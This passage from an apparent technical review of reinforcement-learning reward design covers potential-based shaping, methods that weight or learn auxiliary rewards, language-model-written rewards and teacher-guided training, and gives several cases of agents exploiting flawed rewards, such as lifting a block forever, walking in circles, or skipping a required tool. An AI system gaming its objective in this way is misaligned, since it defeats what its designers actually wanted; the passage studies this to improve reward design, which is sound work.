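| Wall, 7 by 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 by 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The shortest-path potential helped a lot in the lava task, although the improvement with the larger view was barely statistically significant. Without shaping, the agent mainly struggled to find the gap, and this potential guides it through. The straight-line potential often guides it toward the lava instead. In the wall task, the agent already learned well without shaping, so shaping had little to add and could do harm.

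Some of the harm came from the rule that the potential must be zero at the end of an episode. Both potentials were negative, so falling into the lava raised the potential to zero. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gave a reward of about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, shaping adds no more reward for dying than for reaching the goal, so the best policy still avoids the lava. But the untrained agent responded to the immediate reward. With the larger view, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava under this potential, compared with 23% without shaping. The guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy does not make training safe, which would matter for a real robot.

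With the smaller view, three of the ten shortest-path runs in the wall task got stuck in loops and never learned. The researchers suspected the small reward for standing still, which was like the 0.40 for dropping the block. They shifted the potential so that standing still was penalised instead, but two of ten new runs still failed, so the cause is unknown.

The successful potential also required a map of each grid, which the agent never saw. Designers who can calculate the shortest path to the goal already know much of the solution. The ideal potential requires even more, and *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) calls the idea circular because the designer would have to solve the task to help the learner solve it. The paper's method instead uses the learner's current estimates as the potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar report that this helped in some environments and slowed learning in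 others. A vision-language model can also supply the potential by scoring how close each state looks to the goal. Its mistakes can't change the best policy, but *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning without limit.

Knowing the exact solution doesn't guarantee that shaping will help either. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a simulated trading game whose best policy the researchers could calculate. They trained five pairs of PPO agents, and one agent in each pair received a shaping reward with the exact best return as its potential. The shaped agents did better in three of the five pairs, but the average gain of 1.57 was well within the margin of error (−5.00 to 8.14). Shaping also increased the spread of per-step rewards by about 75%. A perfect potential evidently didn't make the task easy, though five pairs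 are too few to rule out a useful gain.

Shaping is most promising when the learner struggles to find the goal and the designer knows roughly where it is. To address shaping's limits, Gupta and colleagues use a second optimisation process to learn how to combine the extra reward with the original one.

### Keeping the hint out of the objective

Designers who want to use an extra reward that doesn't fit the potential-based form can train a separate policy on it. *Action Guidance* (2020) does this for strategy games. Auxiliary agents learn from detailed but imperfect rewards, and early in training the main agent often takes the actions they choose. The main agent learns only from its own sparse reward, so the extra rewards affect its experience without changing its objective.

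*Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias* (Yang, Meyer and de Nijs, 2025) extends the idea to teams of agents. Its framework, MATE, trains one policy on the original reward and another on each assistance reward (the paper's term for a hint). At every step, a controller chooses which policy will act. The controller learns from the original reward alone, so it can stop using an assistance policy that does badly. All the policies learn from shared experience, so when an assistance policy happens to win, the policy trained on the original reward can learn from that example.

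The researchers tested MATE in the video game StarCraft, in battles where the learner's team had three marines. The original reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and the assistance reward counted only the damage the team dealt. Agents that maximised damage took no care to survive and won about half their battles. Adding the two rewards together gave much the same result, even when they were weighted. The reward for winning was too sparse to learn from by itself. MATE won close to 100% of its battles with both of the learning algorithms the researchers tried. So did IRAT, an earlier method that also trains separate policies, with the one algorithm on which they compared the two methods.

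The evidence comes from one small battle with one kind of hint, and the framework has to train a policy for every hint. Yang and colleagues claim that it converges to the best policy if the underlying algorithm does, as Q-learning with a table does. This gives less assurance about their experiments, which use neural networks.

The same separation would make the lifting bonus in Reward B harmless. Designers could give Reward A to the controller and use the bonus only to train an assistance policy. That policy would learn to lift and drop the block forever, but the controller could use it to pick up the block and then switch to a policy that carries the block to the shelf. This works only if the designers know which part of their reward defines the task and which part is only a hint. If they gave the controller all of Reward B, it would learn to keep using the lifting policy.

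## Can a learner find out how far to trust an extra reward?

The lifting bonus in Reward B does not change the best policy if it is small enough. Suppose the bonus is w instead of 1, with γ still at 0.95. Going straight to the shelf is worth 6.63 + w and lifting forever is worth 10.26w, so delivery is better when w is below about 0.72. Designers can rarely do this calculation for a real task, but a program could search for a good weight by training robots with different weights and measuring how much each robot earns under Reward A.

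### One reward to train, another to judge

Such a search trains the robot on one reward and evaluates it by another. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) formalized this separation as what is now called the optimal reward problem. They start from a fitness function, which scores everything a learner does in its lifetime. The optimal reward is the one that gives the learner the highest expected fitness across the environments it might face. This reward depends on the learner as well as the task, and it may differ from the fitness function.

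In one experiment, a simulated animal lives for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by 1 for every step it isn't hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but the animal can't eat while it is thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst. Every reward that beat the best purely food-based reward penalised thirst, and a penalty of about 0.04 worked best. When the reward for not being thirsty was too large, the animal didn't eat often enough.

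Rewarding drinking treats a means as an end, which is the fault in Reward B. But the drinking reward helped here because the search had checked its size against fitness.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that such rewards help by making up for the learner's limitations. Their simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors and notices a worm only when the bird and the worm are in the same square. The designers want it to eat as many worms as possible.

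| Bird | Worms eaten per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 600 |
| Rewarded only for eating | About 1 |
| Given the best reward found | 7,450 |
| Remembers which squares it has checked | 11,530 |

The best reward gave far more weight to trying actions the bird hadn't taken recently than to eating. This led the bird to search systematically, which partly made up for its lack of memory.

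In another version, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. A reward other than the designers' own helped at intermediate planning depths, but none did better once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere on the grid. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a learner without limitations never needs a reward that differs from its designers' goal. If so, these rewards can make up for an uninformative reward only when the designers' goal is already right.

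### A loop inside a loop

Testing thousands of rewards one at a time is practical only for small tasks. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, the same three researchers instead improved the reward gradually while the agent was learning. Gupta and colleagues do something similar with a method called BARFI, which combines a primary reward with a designer's hint:

r̃ = φ₁ + φ₂ × (primary reward) + φ₃ × (hint)

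The method learns all three φ terms, each of which can vary from state to state. The first is a reward, and the other two are weights.

The inner loop trains a policy on r̃, using an adjustable discount factor γ̃, until the policy settles. The outer loop then measures J, the policy's expected return under the primary reward alone. It adjusts the φ terms and γ̃ to maximise

J − λγ̃

where λ sets the strength of a penalty on looking far ahead. Without this penalty, the method might as well ignore the hint, since the primary reward alone has the same best policy. A learner with a small γ̃ largely disregards later rewards, so it does well only if r̃ quickly shows which action is right. Frequent rewards aren't enough for this. A reward of −1 in every state except the goal arrives constantly but doesn't show the way to the goal. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) also recommends rewards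 that work over a short horizon, along with a clear gap in value between the best action and the rest.

The outer loop has to predict how a small change in a weight would alter the finished policy, and retraining the policy for every possible change would take too long. But the inner loop stops where its average update, Δ, is zero. Changing a weight makes Δ slightly different from zero, and the policy's parameters θ must then shift until Δ is zero again. This gives

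dθ/dφ = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹ × ∂Δ/∂φ

To find which way to move the reward weights, the learner multiplies their effect on the policy's parameters by dJ/dθ, the effect of those parameters on the primary return. Gupta and colleagues approximate the matrix inverse this calculation requires, which keeps the amount of computation roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

In the block task, Reward A would be the primary reward and the lifting bonus the hint. If the hint has a weight of 1, the trained robot lifts the block forever and earns nothing under Reward A. If the weight is below 0.72, it delivers the block and earns 6.63. But lowering the weight from 1 to 0.99 changes nothing, so the outer loop gets no signal that lowering the weight helps. Gupta and colleagues solve this by penalising large policy parameters in the inner loop, which keeps the policy from committing completely to one behaviour.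 The robot should then deliver slightly more often each time the weight falls.

### Good hints and bad hints

Gupta and colleagues tested the method with helpful and harmful hints. In the pole-balancing task, one hint rewarded a good controller's actions, and the other rewarded the opposite actions. In Mountain Car, one hint rewarded the car for pushing in the direction it was already moving, which is a good strategy, and the other rewarded speed, which is only loosely related to success.

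| Task and top score | Hint | Score with the hint simply added | Score with BARFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing (500) | Good actions | 498.9 | 487.2 |
| Pole balancing (500) | Opposite actions | 9.0 | 475.5 |
| Mountain Car (1) | Pushing with the motion | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mountain Car (1) | Speed | 0.63 | 0.90 |

BARFI did about as well as adding the extra reward directly to the primary reward when the extra reward was good, and much better when it was bad.

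A hint that is always wrong may be an easy test, however. The learner can reduce the hint's weight to zero or make it negative, and if the hint always recommends the opposite of the right action, a negative weight turns it into good advice. Something like this happened on a small grid where the goal was worth 100 and the hint gave 50 for entering the centre. An ordinary learner circled the centre to collect the hint, while BARFI learned a negative weight there and reached the goal.

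A partly wrong hint is harder to use because no single weight works in every state. On the same grid, the researchers used a hint that drew the agent towards the goal when it was near the goal but held it back near the start. Because the weight could vary between states, BARFI learned to cancel the hint near the start and keep using it near the goal.

BARFI also worked on a simulated running robot with a hint that penalised effort. When the researchers quadrupled the penalty, the ordinary learners made no progress but BARFI still learned. This was the most complex of the four tasks, and the policy was a neural network with a single layer of 32 units. All the experiments together took about 15 years of computing time on a single processor thread. The theory assumes that the inner loop settles before each change of weights, but in practice the loop ran for only 15 updates between changes.

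### What if the primary reward is wrong?

Gupta and colleagues call a hint misspecified if the best policy under the primary reward plus the hint might not be the best under the primary reward alone. Under this definition, the primary reward is always correct, and none of their experiments uses a faulty primary reward.

The block task shows what would happen if the primary reward were wrong and the hint were right. This time Reward B is the primary reward, and the hint is the penalty of 0.3 for dropping the block, which makes delivery the best policy.

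| Weight on the penalty | Trained behaviour | Return under Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Going straight to the shelf | 7.63 |
| 0 | Lifting forever | 10.26 |

The outer loop uses only the last column, so it would reduce the weight to about 0.90, where the robot goes back to lifting forever. It would discard a useful correction for the same reason it discards a bad hint. The penalty on γ̃ wouldn't prevent this, because φ₁ can make either behaviour immediately rewarding. The method might find the lifting cycle sooner than ordinary training would.

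BARFI therefore protects a good primary reward against bad hints, but it also stops hints from correcting a primary reward that is wrong. A designer who suspects that the primary reward is wrong needs another source of information about the task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, for example, uses human preferences to correct the reward.

### Training wheels for robots

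A simpler way to adjust the weights is to treat the adjustment itself as a reinforcement learning task. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Training Wheels*, use a teacher that suggests weights instead of actions. The student robot receives

primary reward + w₁ × (first extra reward) + w₂ × (second extra reward) + …

Every few episodes, the teacher takes the recent weights and rewards as input and sets each weight between 0 and 1. The teacher's reward is the student's primary reward, so the teacher learns which weights tend to be followed by success.

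The researchers tried this on two simulated tasks, both with a primary reward for reaching a target. In the first, a robot had to drive through narrow corridors, with extra rewards for making progress and keeping a safe distance from obstacles, and a penalty for collisions. In the second, a vehicle had to cross steep, rough ground, with extra rewards for progress and speed, and penalties for stalling and for tilting too far.

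| Method | Corridors: success | Rough ground: success |
|---|---|---|
| Weights set by the teacher | 82.7% | 76.7% |
| Weights fixed by experts | 80.3% | 34.4% |
| Random weights | 76.2% | 12.2% |
| Conventional planner, no learning | 71.0% | 53.3% |

The gain in the corridors is about the size of the margin of error. On rough ground the gain is much larger, and the poor results with random weights suggest that it didn't come just from varying the weights. But the experts' weights were easy to beat there, since they did worse than a planner that learned nothing. On a real vehicle a tenth of full size, the policy trained with the teacher succeeded in all five trials, compared with two out of five for the experts' weights, but five trials are too few to show how large the advantage is.

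Although the method is named after training wheels, it never removed the extra rewards. On rough ground, the weight on progress fell from 0.45 to 0.32, while the weights on speed and on the penalty for stalling both rose to 0.65. The weight on the penalty for tilting rose from 0.47 to 0.55 and then fell to 0.42.

The method ultimately relies on the reward for reaching the target. That reward ignores how far the vehicle tilts, so it gives the teacher no incentive to discourage tilting unless tilting prevents the vehicle from arriving. In simulation, the vehicle pitched forwards or backwards by an average of 6.1°, compared with 5.3° under the experts' weights. The real vehicle, however, tilted less with the method than with the experts' weights.

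### Rewards written by a language model

BARFI and Reward Training Wheels both need a person to write the hints. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had a language model, GPT-4, write the entire reward function as code. They based their definition of the problem on later work by Singh and colleagues, but replaced fitness with a task score F.

Eureka gives the model a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. The model writes 16 reward functions, and Eureka trains a policy on each and measures its task score. The model then receives the code of the best one, with a summary of how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. After five rounds, Eureka keeps the reward with the highest score. Ma and colleagues ran this search five times, testing up to 400 rewards for each task.

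Across 29 simulated robot tasks, Eureka's rewards did at least as well as rewards written by experts on 24, and the average improvement was 52%. The comparison somewhat favours Eureka, since it chose its rewards by the same score used to compare the results. On the other hand, the researchers used existing training settings that already worked well with the experts' rewards.

The summary of the reward's parts mattered because a task score alone doesn't show which part is failing. Removing the summary reduced performance by an average of 28.6% on the nine tasks where the researchers tested this. On a few tasks, Eureka's rewards were negatively correlated with the experts' rewards but worked much better. As with the thirsty animal, a reward can train a learner well without resembling one a person would write.

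A language model's first attempt at a reward is less dependable. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tested rewards written by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, mainly on grid puzzles. In one puzzle, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model's reward included 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, solving the puzzle only about 5% of the time.

The researchers therefore let the model revise its reward up to three times after short training runs. If the agent collected a lot of reward but rarely succeeded, the system warned the model that the reward might be open to hacking.

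| Puzzle | Original reward only | Model's first attempt | After revision | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, large grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Gap in a line of lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revision helped most on the two puzzles with keys, where the agent has to complete several steps in order. On the other two, the original reward alone worked best. The system couldn't detect this because it never ran training without an extra reward, whereas BARFI can reduce an extra reward's weight to zero.

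The warnings may not explain much of the improvement. A general list of common mistakes, without warnings about the particular reward, was enough to reach 87.6% and 70.7% on the two puzzles with keys. When the researchers gave this kind of advice from the start to three models, including the much stronger Claude Opus 5, revision had no statistically reliable benefit. Writing several rewards and keeping the best also worked well.

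Eureka ultimately relies on its task score, and the puzzle system relies on the success rate. The warning about hacking also depends on the success rate, because it compares the reward the agent collects with how often it succeeds. The warning produced false alarms on running tasks, which have no simple measure of success.

### Where does the task score come from?

A task score can be easier to write than a training reward because it doesn't have to guide an untrained learner. For robots that move objects, Eureka's score records whether the robot succeeded. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) uses measurements of a simulated network's performance as its score.

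For other tasks, the score is no easier to write than the reward. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which applies the approach to a racing game, points out that success may be too vague or too complex to express as a number. Its search for a reward doesn't use a task score. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) introduces LEARN-Opt, which also needs no evaluation measure from its designers. Its evaluator is based on a language model, so the system depends on that model's judgment of success. If the evaluator, like Reward B, scored lifting above delivery, a more thorough search would only find a reward that teaches lifting better.

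Ma and colleagues replaced the task score with a person's feedback when they taught a simulated humanoid to run. After each round, the person watched the robot and described what it should do differently, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. This robot ran a little more slowly than the one trained on the reward with the best task score, but its gait was safer and more stable. A large majority of the 20 people who watched videos of both robots preferred the slower one.

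## Can a teacher's suggested actions get a robot past a poor reward?

Designers can also keep the reward unchanged and give the robot a teacher, which is a policy or model that suggests actions. Under Reward A, an untrained robot almost never reaches the shelf, so a teacher whose suggestions lead there could give it the successes it needs to learn from. Under Reward B, the robot already earns plenty of reward by lifting and dropping the block, so the teacher would have to steer it away from doing that.

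### Four ways to use a teacher

Moroncelli and colleagues classify these methods by whether the teacher controls the robot or only adds a term to its training, and by whether the teacher is used throughout training or removed partway through.

| | Teacher stays | Teacher leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher controls the robot | Policy mixing | Jump-start learning |
| Teacher adds a training term | Action matching | VLAJS |

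In policy mixing, the teacher takes control at a share β of the steps. Jump-start learning switches from teacher to learner after h steps of each episode:

π_t = π_teacher if t ≤ h, and π_learner if t > h

As training goes on, h shrinks to zero. Action matching leaves the learner in control and adds the squared distance between its action and the teacher's to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

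loss = L_RL + ‖a_learner − a_teacher‖²

Here L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, which falls as the expected return rises.

Unlike a teacher that only takes control, action matching changes the robot's objective, so it could in principle repair Reward B. Suppose it subtracts a penalty of c for every action that differs from the teacher's, and the teacher always carries the block to the shelf. With γ at 0.95, lifting and dropping the block forever loses 9.74c, because every drop differs from the teacher's choice, while going straight to the shelf loses nothing. Delivery becomes the best policy once c is above 0.27. But the repair lasts only as long as the penalty, and a permanent penalty also discourages the robot from departing from the teacher's mistakes.

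### Starting close to the goal

In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), the teacher at first controls nearly the whole episode, and the learner takes over for the last few steps. Each time their combined performance passes a threshold, the teacher hands over a little earlier.

In the block task, the teacher would first carry the block to the cell next to the shelf, where the robot must find the one correct move out of four. Once the robot had learned that move, the teacher would stop two cells away, and the robot would again have only one new move to find. If a single success were enough to learn each move, the robot would need about 4 attempts per cell, or 32 in all.

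Uchendu and colleagues prove a more general result. A learner that explores by trying random actions can need an amount of experience that grows exponentially with the length of the task. With a jump start, the growth is only polynomial if the teacher visits the states that the best policy visits:

d_best(s) / d_teacher(s) ≤ C

Here d is the probability that a policy is in state s at a given step, and the limit C must hold for every state and step. For tasks small enough to store in a table, their bound on the remaining shortfall in return is proportional to

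C H^(5/2) S^(1/2) A / T^(1/2)

where H is the horizon, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the amount of training. Doubling the horizon therefore takes at most about 32 times as much training, if nothing else changes. Going straight to a shelf 16 cells away by random moves, by contrast, takes 65,536 times as many attempts as going to one 8 cells away.

The teacher can choose bad actions as long as it passes through the right states. A teacher that carries the block to the shelf but fails to put it down would still be useful. Uchendu and colleagues warn that a teacher that stands still could make learning slower than random exploration. The theorem also measures the shortfall by the reward the robot receives, so under Reward B it doesn't show that the robot will learn to deliver the block.

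The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot arm that saw its surroundings through a camera and got a reward only for lifting an object. They trained the teacher to copy successful demonstrations. With 20 demonstrations, the jump-started robot learned to pick up an object in 91% of attempts. The same learning algorithm, given the demonstrations as data but no jump start, had a success rate of zero. In a harder version, where only one particular object earned the reward, the success rate was 54% with the jump start and 29% without it.

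Most of the benefit seems to come from the states the teacher reaches. Choosing h at random in every episode eventually worked about as well as shrinking it gradually, although learning was slower at first. The advantage also depended on having few demonstrations. With 20,000 demonstrations, every method, including one that only copied them, learned to pick up an object at least 92% of the time.

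### Matching every action

*Refined Policy Distillation* (Jülg, Burgard and Walter, 2025) uses action matching throughout training. The teachers are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. The student is a much smaller policy trained with PPO on simulated tasks from the ManiSkill collection.

The teachers were poor at most of these tasks, even after further training in the simulator. A VLA called Octo picked up a cube and brought it to a target 9% of the time, yet its student reached about 80%. PPO without a teacher also reached about 80%, but more slowly and less steadily. A teacher with a low success rate can still make useful suggestions, because one that makes a single mistake at the end of every attempt has a success rate of zero even though most of its actions are right.

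The teacher helped more when the reward was sparse (1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 otherwise). The guided students did better than plain PPO on all six main tasks, and plain PPO learned nothing on most of them. For these runs the researchers raised γ from 0.8 to 0.99. At 0.8, a reward on the last of 50 steps would have been discounted to 0.002% of its full value when calculated from the first step, compared with 61% at 0.99.

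How strictly a student copies its teacher also matters. One version of the method pushed the student to make its actions less and less random as it imitated Octo. That student stopped improving when it was only slightly better than Octo.

### A shortcut that the teacher shared

Two extra tasks provide rare evidence of what a teacher does when the reward is misaligned. In one, the robot should pull a cube towards itself with a red tool. In the other, PokeCube, it should push the cube to a target with a blue peg. The sparse reward depends only on where the cube ends up. According to ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.poke_cube*, a PokeCube attempt succeeds if the cube is near the target and the robot is still. The code also checks whether the robot is holding the peg, but doesn't use this to determine success.

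The VLAs had no training on these two tasks. They ignored the tools and moved the cube directly, which succeeded 10% to 12% of the time. With the sparse reward, their students learned to do the same, more successfully than plain PPO. The teachers had therefore helped their students find a shortcut around the original instructions, so Jülg and colleagues reinterpreted the tasks as pushing and pulling a cube with a distracting object nearby.

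A teacher that used the tools would have given the students a better start, but the shortcut would still have earned more under the sparse reward wherever it was quicker. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, finishing 10 steps sooner makes the final reward worth about 11% more.

The researchers also tried a detailed reward that encourages the robot to use the tool. With this reward, the VLA's suggestions hindered learning, and the students failed to learn tasks on which plain PPO did better. Even this reward may not rule out the shortcut. In ManiSkill's code for PokeCube, the robot gets up to 2 points per step for reaching towards the peg, 4 to 6 for grasping it and at least 7 for holding it against the cube in the right position, but any successful step earns 10 points, however the cube reached the goal.

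### Using only the direction

VLAJS, the method of Moroncelli and colleagues, uses its teacher less. The learner queries a VLA for suggestions at no more than 20% of steps, and the VLA never controls the robot. Each suggestion is a small movement, which the method divides into even smaller ones that serve as training targets for the next few steps.

VLAJS also replaces the squared distance with a loss that depends only on direction:

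direction loss = 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x is the learner's movement and y is the teacher's, so the fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. The method calculates this separately for moving and turning the gripper, and leaves the learner to work out from the reward when to open and close it. If the teacher suggests moving 4 cm to the right, the two losses compare as follows:

| Learner's movement | Squared distance | Direction loss |
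|---|---|---|
| 4 cm to the right | 0 | 0 |
| 1 cm to the right | 9 | 0 |
| 4 cm at an angle of 60° | 16 | 0.5 |
| 1 cm to the left | 25 | 2 |

Action matching penalises a careful 1 cm movement in the right direction, even though a robot about to touch an object may need to move that way. The direction loss lets the learner choose the size of its movements. This is useful because VLAs issue commands at a lower rate than the learner and may suggest movements on a different scale.

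The guidance fades as the reward improves. The number of suggestions in each round of training is

N = max(N_min, ⌊N_max e^(−κΔ)⌋)

where Δ is the recent gain in average reward, κ sets how quickly guidance fades, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. With N_max = 10, N_min = 0 and κ = 1, the learner gets 10 suggestions while the reward is flat, 3 when it has risen by 1 and 1 when it has risen by 2. The weight on the direction loss shrinks on the same schedule.

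Guidance ends for good once the reward has risen steadily for several rounds and passed a threshold of 3. The paper's text applies the threshold to the average reward, while its pseudocode applies it to the gain. The researchers chose 3 because the reward tended to hover around 2 in runs that got stuck.

### Tasks ten times as long

The first experiment made four ManiSkill tasks ten times longer. It tested a version of action matching, not VLAJS itself. In this version, the VLA occasionally suggests actions throughout training, because computing suggestions at every step would have taken too long.

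| Method | Success at the set budget | Average success over all of training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Occasional action matching, weaker VLA | 8.3% | 12.8% |
| Occasional action matching, stronger VLA | 40.3% | 37.6% |

The researchers set the budget for each task as a number of steps. Both teachers were versions of a VLA called OpenVLA, with success rates of about 10% and 40%. A few suggestions evidently help a lot in a long task if the teacher is good enough, but the researchers never withdrew this teacher, so the experiment doesn't show how the robot would do without it.

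### Simplified rewards

The second experiment kept the tasks at moderate lengths and simplified their rewards. It compared plain PPO, VLAJS and a version of VLAJS that uses the squared distance instead of the direction loss. Both guided methods fade and end guidance by the same rules. The middle columns of the table give success rates at the budget, which ranged from 1.9 million to 37.7 million steps.

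| Task | PPO | Temporary action matching | VLAJS | PPO, average over all of training | Likely fault in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickCube-v1 | 88.7% | 59.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | None evident |
| PickCube-v2 | 0.0% | 1.1% | 95.1% | 59.6% | Uninformative |
| PickPlaceCube-v1 | 45.4% | 86.7% | 39.1% | 70.3% | Uninformative |
| PickPlaceCube-v2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65.9% | 0.0% | Unclear |
| LiftPegUpright-v1 | 84.8% | 0.8% | 80.3% | 85.9% | None evident |
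| LiftPegUpright-v2 | 16.9% | 0.3% | 91.5% | 76.6% | Uninformative |
| LiftPegUpright-v3 | 13.2% | 19.2% | 63.3% | 58.4% | Uninformative |
| PokeCube-v2 | 9.9% | 75.1% | 81.4% | 36.9% | Unclear |
| PushCube-v2 | 49.1% | 75.6% | 94.4% | 96.5% | Mildly uninformative |
| Average | 34.2% | 35.3% | 78.1% | 61.8% | |

The paper's results include two exceptions to its claim that VLAJS is better on every task. On PickPlaceCube-v1, VLAJS did much worse than temporary action matching and slightly worse than PPO. On LiftPegUpright-v1, it did slightly worse than PPO.

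With only six training runs per method, many of the differences are uncertain. The 95% interval for VLAJS spans 0% to 100% on both PickPlaceCube-v2 and LiftPegUpright-v3, so some runs evidently succeeded completely while others failed. VLAJS is clearly ahead of both PPO and action matching only on PickCube-v2, LiftPegUpright-v2 and PushCube-v2. On PokeCube-v2, it is clearly ahead of PPO but not of action matching.

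Measuring success at a single moment also exaggerates the lead of a method that learns early. On PushCube-v2, PPO was 45 points behind VLAJS at the budget, but its success rate over all of training averaged 96.5%, against 98.4% for VLAJS. Across the nine tasks, these averages were 61.8% for PPO and 78.4% for VLAJS, a gap of 17 points, compared with 44 at the budget. Without PickPlaceCube-v2, which PPO never learned, the gap would be about 10 points. VLAJS mostly saves time on tasks that PPO can learn by itself, and the researchers report that it more than halved the experience needed for several of them.

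The direction loss seems to matter a good deal, since temporary action matching was hardly better than PPO at the budget. The effect of removing the teacher is less clear, because the experiment had no version of VLAJS that kept its teacher throughout. Removing it may have improved the policy or only saved computation.

### Were these rewards misaligned?

The paper describes the simplified rewards in general terms, and its example is a reward only for picking up the object. The best evidence about each reward is therefore how PPO did when trained on it alone. If PPO reaches the goal and keeps reaching it, the reward is unlikely to favour some other behaviour.

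On seven of the nine tasks, PPO's success rate averaged at least 58% over all of training, including the early period before it had learned anything. On PickCube-v2, its success rate was still 0% after 9.9 million steps but averaged 59.6% overall, so it must have learned the task well later, a delay typical of an uninformative reward.

The success tests support the same conclusion. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* requires the robot to hold the cube within 2.5 cm of a randomly placed target. A robot rewarded only for picking up the cube would seldom hold it there by chance, so PPO's later success on PickCube-v2 means that either the simplified reward took the target into account or the whole task was to pick up the cube. The standard test in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.lift_peg_upright* likewise requires a peg to stand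 on end on the table, and a reward just for picking up the peg would give the robot no incentive to place it that way.

PickPlaceCube-v2 is harder to judge because PPO never succeeded at it. The reward would be misaligned if it covered only picking up the cube. Some VLAJS runs learned to place the cube and averaged well over all of training, which suggests that the reward favours placing it. But a reward that didn't cover placing wouldn't discourage it either, so the robot might keep placing the cube for some time after learning to do so from the teacher.

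The PokeCube-v2 result is unclear for a different reason. ManiSkill's standard test would count it as a success if a robot pushed the cube with its gripper instead of the peg, as Jülg and colleagues' students did. If the modified task uses the same test, a high success rate doesn't show that the robot used the peg, and the reward and the success measure could share the same mistake.

Another result suggests that the simplified rewards didn't track success closely. When guidance ended, the average return fell for a while even though the success rate held steady or rose. The mismatch was evidently harmless, since success didn't suffer. None of the nine tasks is a clear case of a misaligned reward that VLAJS overcame.

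### Weaker teachers and a real robot

Moroncelli and colleagues repeated the second experiment with Octo and the weaker version of OpenVLA, which each succeeded about 10% of the time. Both still sped up learning, and the researchers concluded that a teacher's success rate isn't critical for VLAJS. In the lengthened tasks, where the squared distance tied the learner to its teacher throughout, the weaker VLA had helped much less. A likely explanation is that a learner that copies only directions, and only for a while, has less opportunity to pick up its teacher's mistakes, but the two experiments also differed in task length and reward.

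The researchers then ran the trained policies on a real Franka Panda arm without further training. In 20 trials per task, VLAJS lifted a cube 70% of the time, compared with 47% for the stronger OpenVLA, and picked up and placed an object 80% of the time, compared with 40%. With so few trials, only the second difference is fairly convincing. VLAJS turned a peg upright in only 20% of trials.

A person's hand entering the scene also made the VLA fail, but VLAJS kept working. VLAJS has an advantage here because it gets object positions from a separate detector instead of working directly from the camera image, and the researchers had chosen a detector that copes well with visual disturbances.

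*Beyond Policy Patches* (2026) reverses the roles and uses small reinforcement learners to teach a vision-language-action model (VLA). Each learner specialises in a critical phase of a task, and the critic trained with it helps choose which actions the VLA imitates. In the other phases, the VLA imitates its own actions to keep its existing abilities. Since the critics' estimates come from the training reward, a fault in that reward could pass to the VLA.

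### When the reward decides that the teacher should go

VLAJS treats a rising reward as a sign that the learner no longer needs help. This makes sense when the reward is uninformative. Under Reward A, where delivery earns 10, the average reward per episode passes 3 only when the robot delivers the block in more than 30% of episodes.

Under Reward B, a robot that lifts the block four times in every episode earns an average of 4 without delivering anything. If its reward rose steadily to that level, the rule would end the teacher's guidance just as the robot was learning to exploit the reward. The number of suggestions would already have fallen by then, because the schedule responds to the same signal. Guidance never resumes, so the robot would be free to improve its lifting cycle.

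The rule can also keep a teacher for too long. If the teacher's suggestions stop the learner from making progress, the reward stays flat, so the suggestions continue. This may partly explain why temporary action matching averaged 45.3% over all of training on LiftPegUpright-v2, while plain PPO averaged 76.6%.

Jump-start learning has the same weakness if it uses the training reward to decide when the learner should take over more of the episode. Any rule for language-model agents that relied on the reward alone would have it too. A separate test of success would be safer if it didn't share the reward's flaw. A rule that used ManiSkill's standard test for PokeCube would still withdraw the teacher from a robot that never touched the peg.

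### What lasts after the teacher leaves

A robot can learn from a teacher how to deliver the block and how much reward delivery earns. Whether it keeps delivering the block depends on how much reward it gets for small departures from the policy it learned.

Suppose the robot has learned to deliver the block and is holding it eight cells from the shelf. By chance, it drops the block, lifts it again, then carries on as usual. This delays the delivery by two steps, which lowers its discounted value by 10γ⁷(1 − γ²) = 0.68. Under Reward A, nothing offsets this loss, so training makes the mistake less likely. Under Reward B, the second lift earns a lifting reward worth 0.95, for a net gain of 0.27, so training makes the mistake more likely. The same is true at any distance of two or more cells from the shelf.

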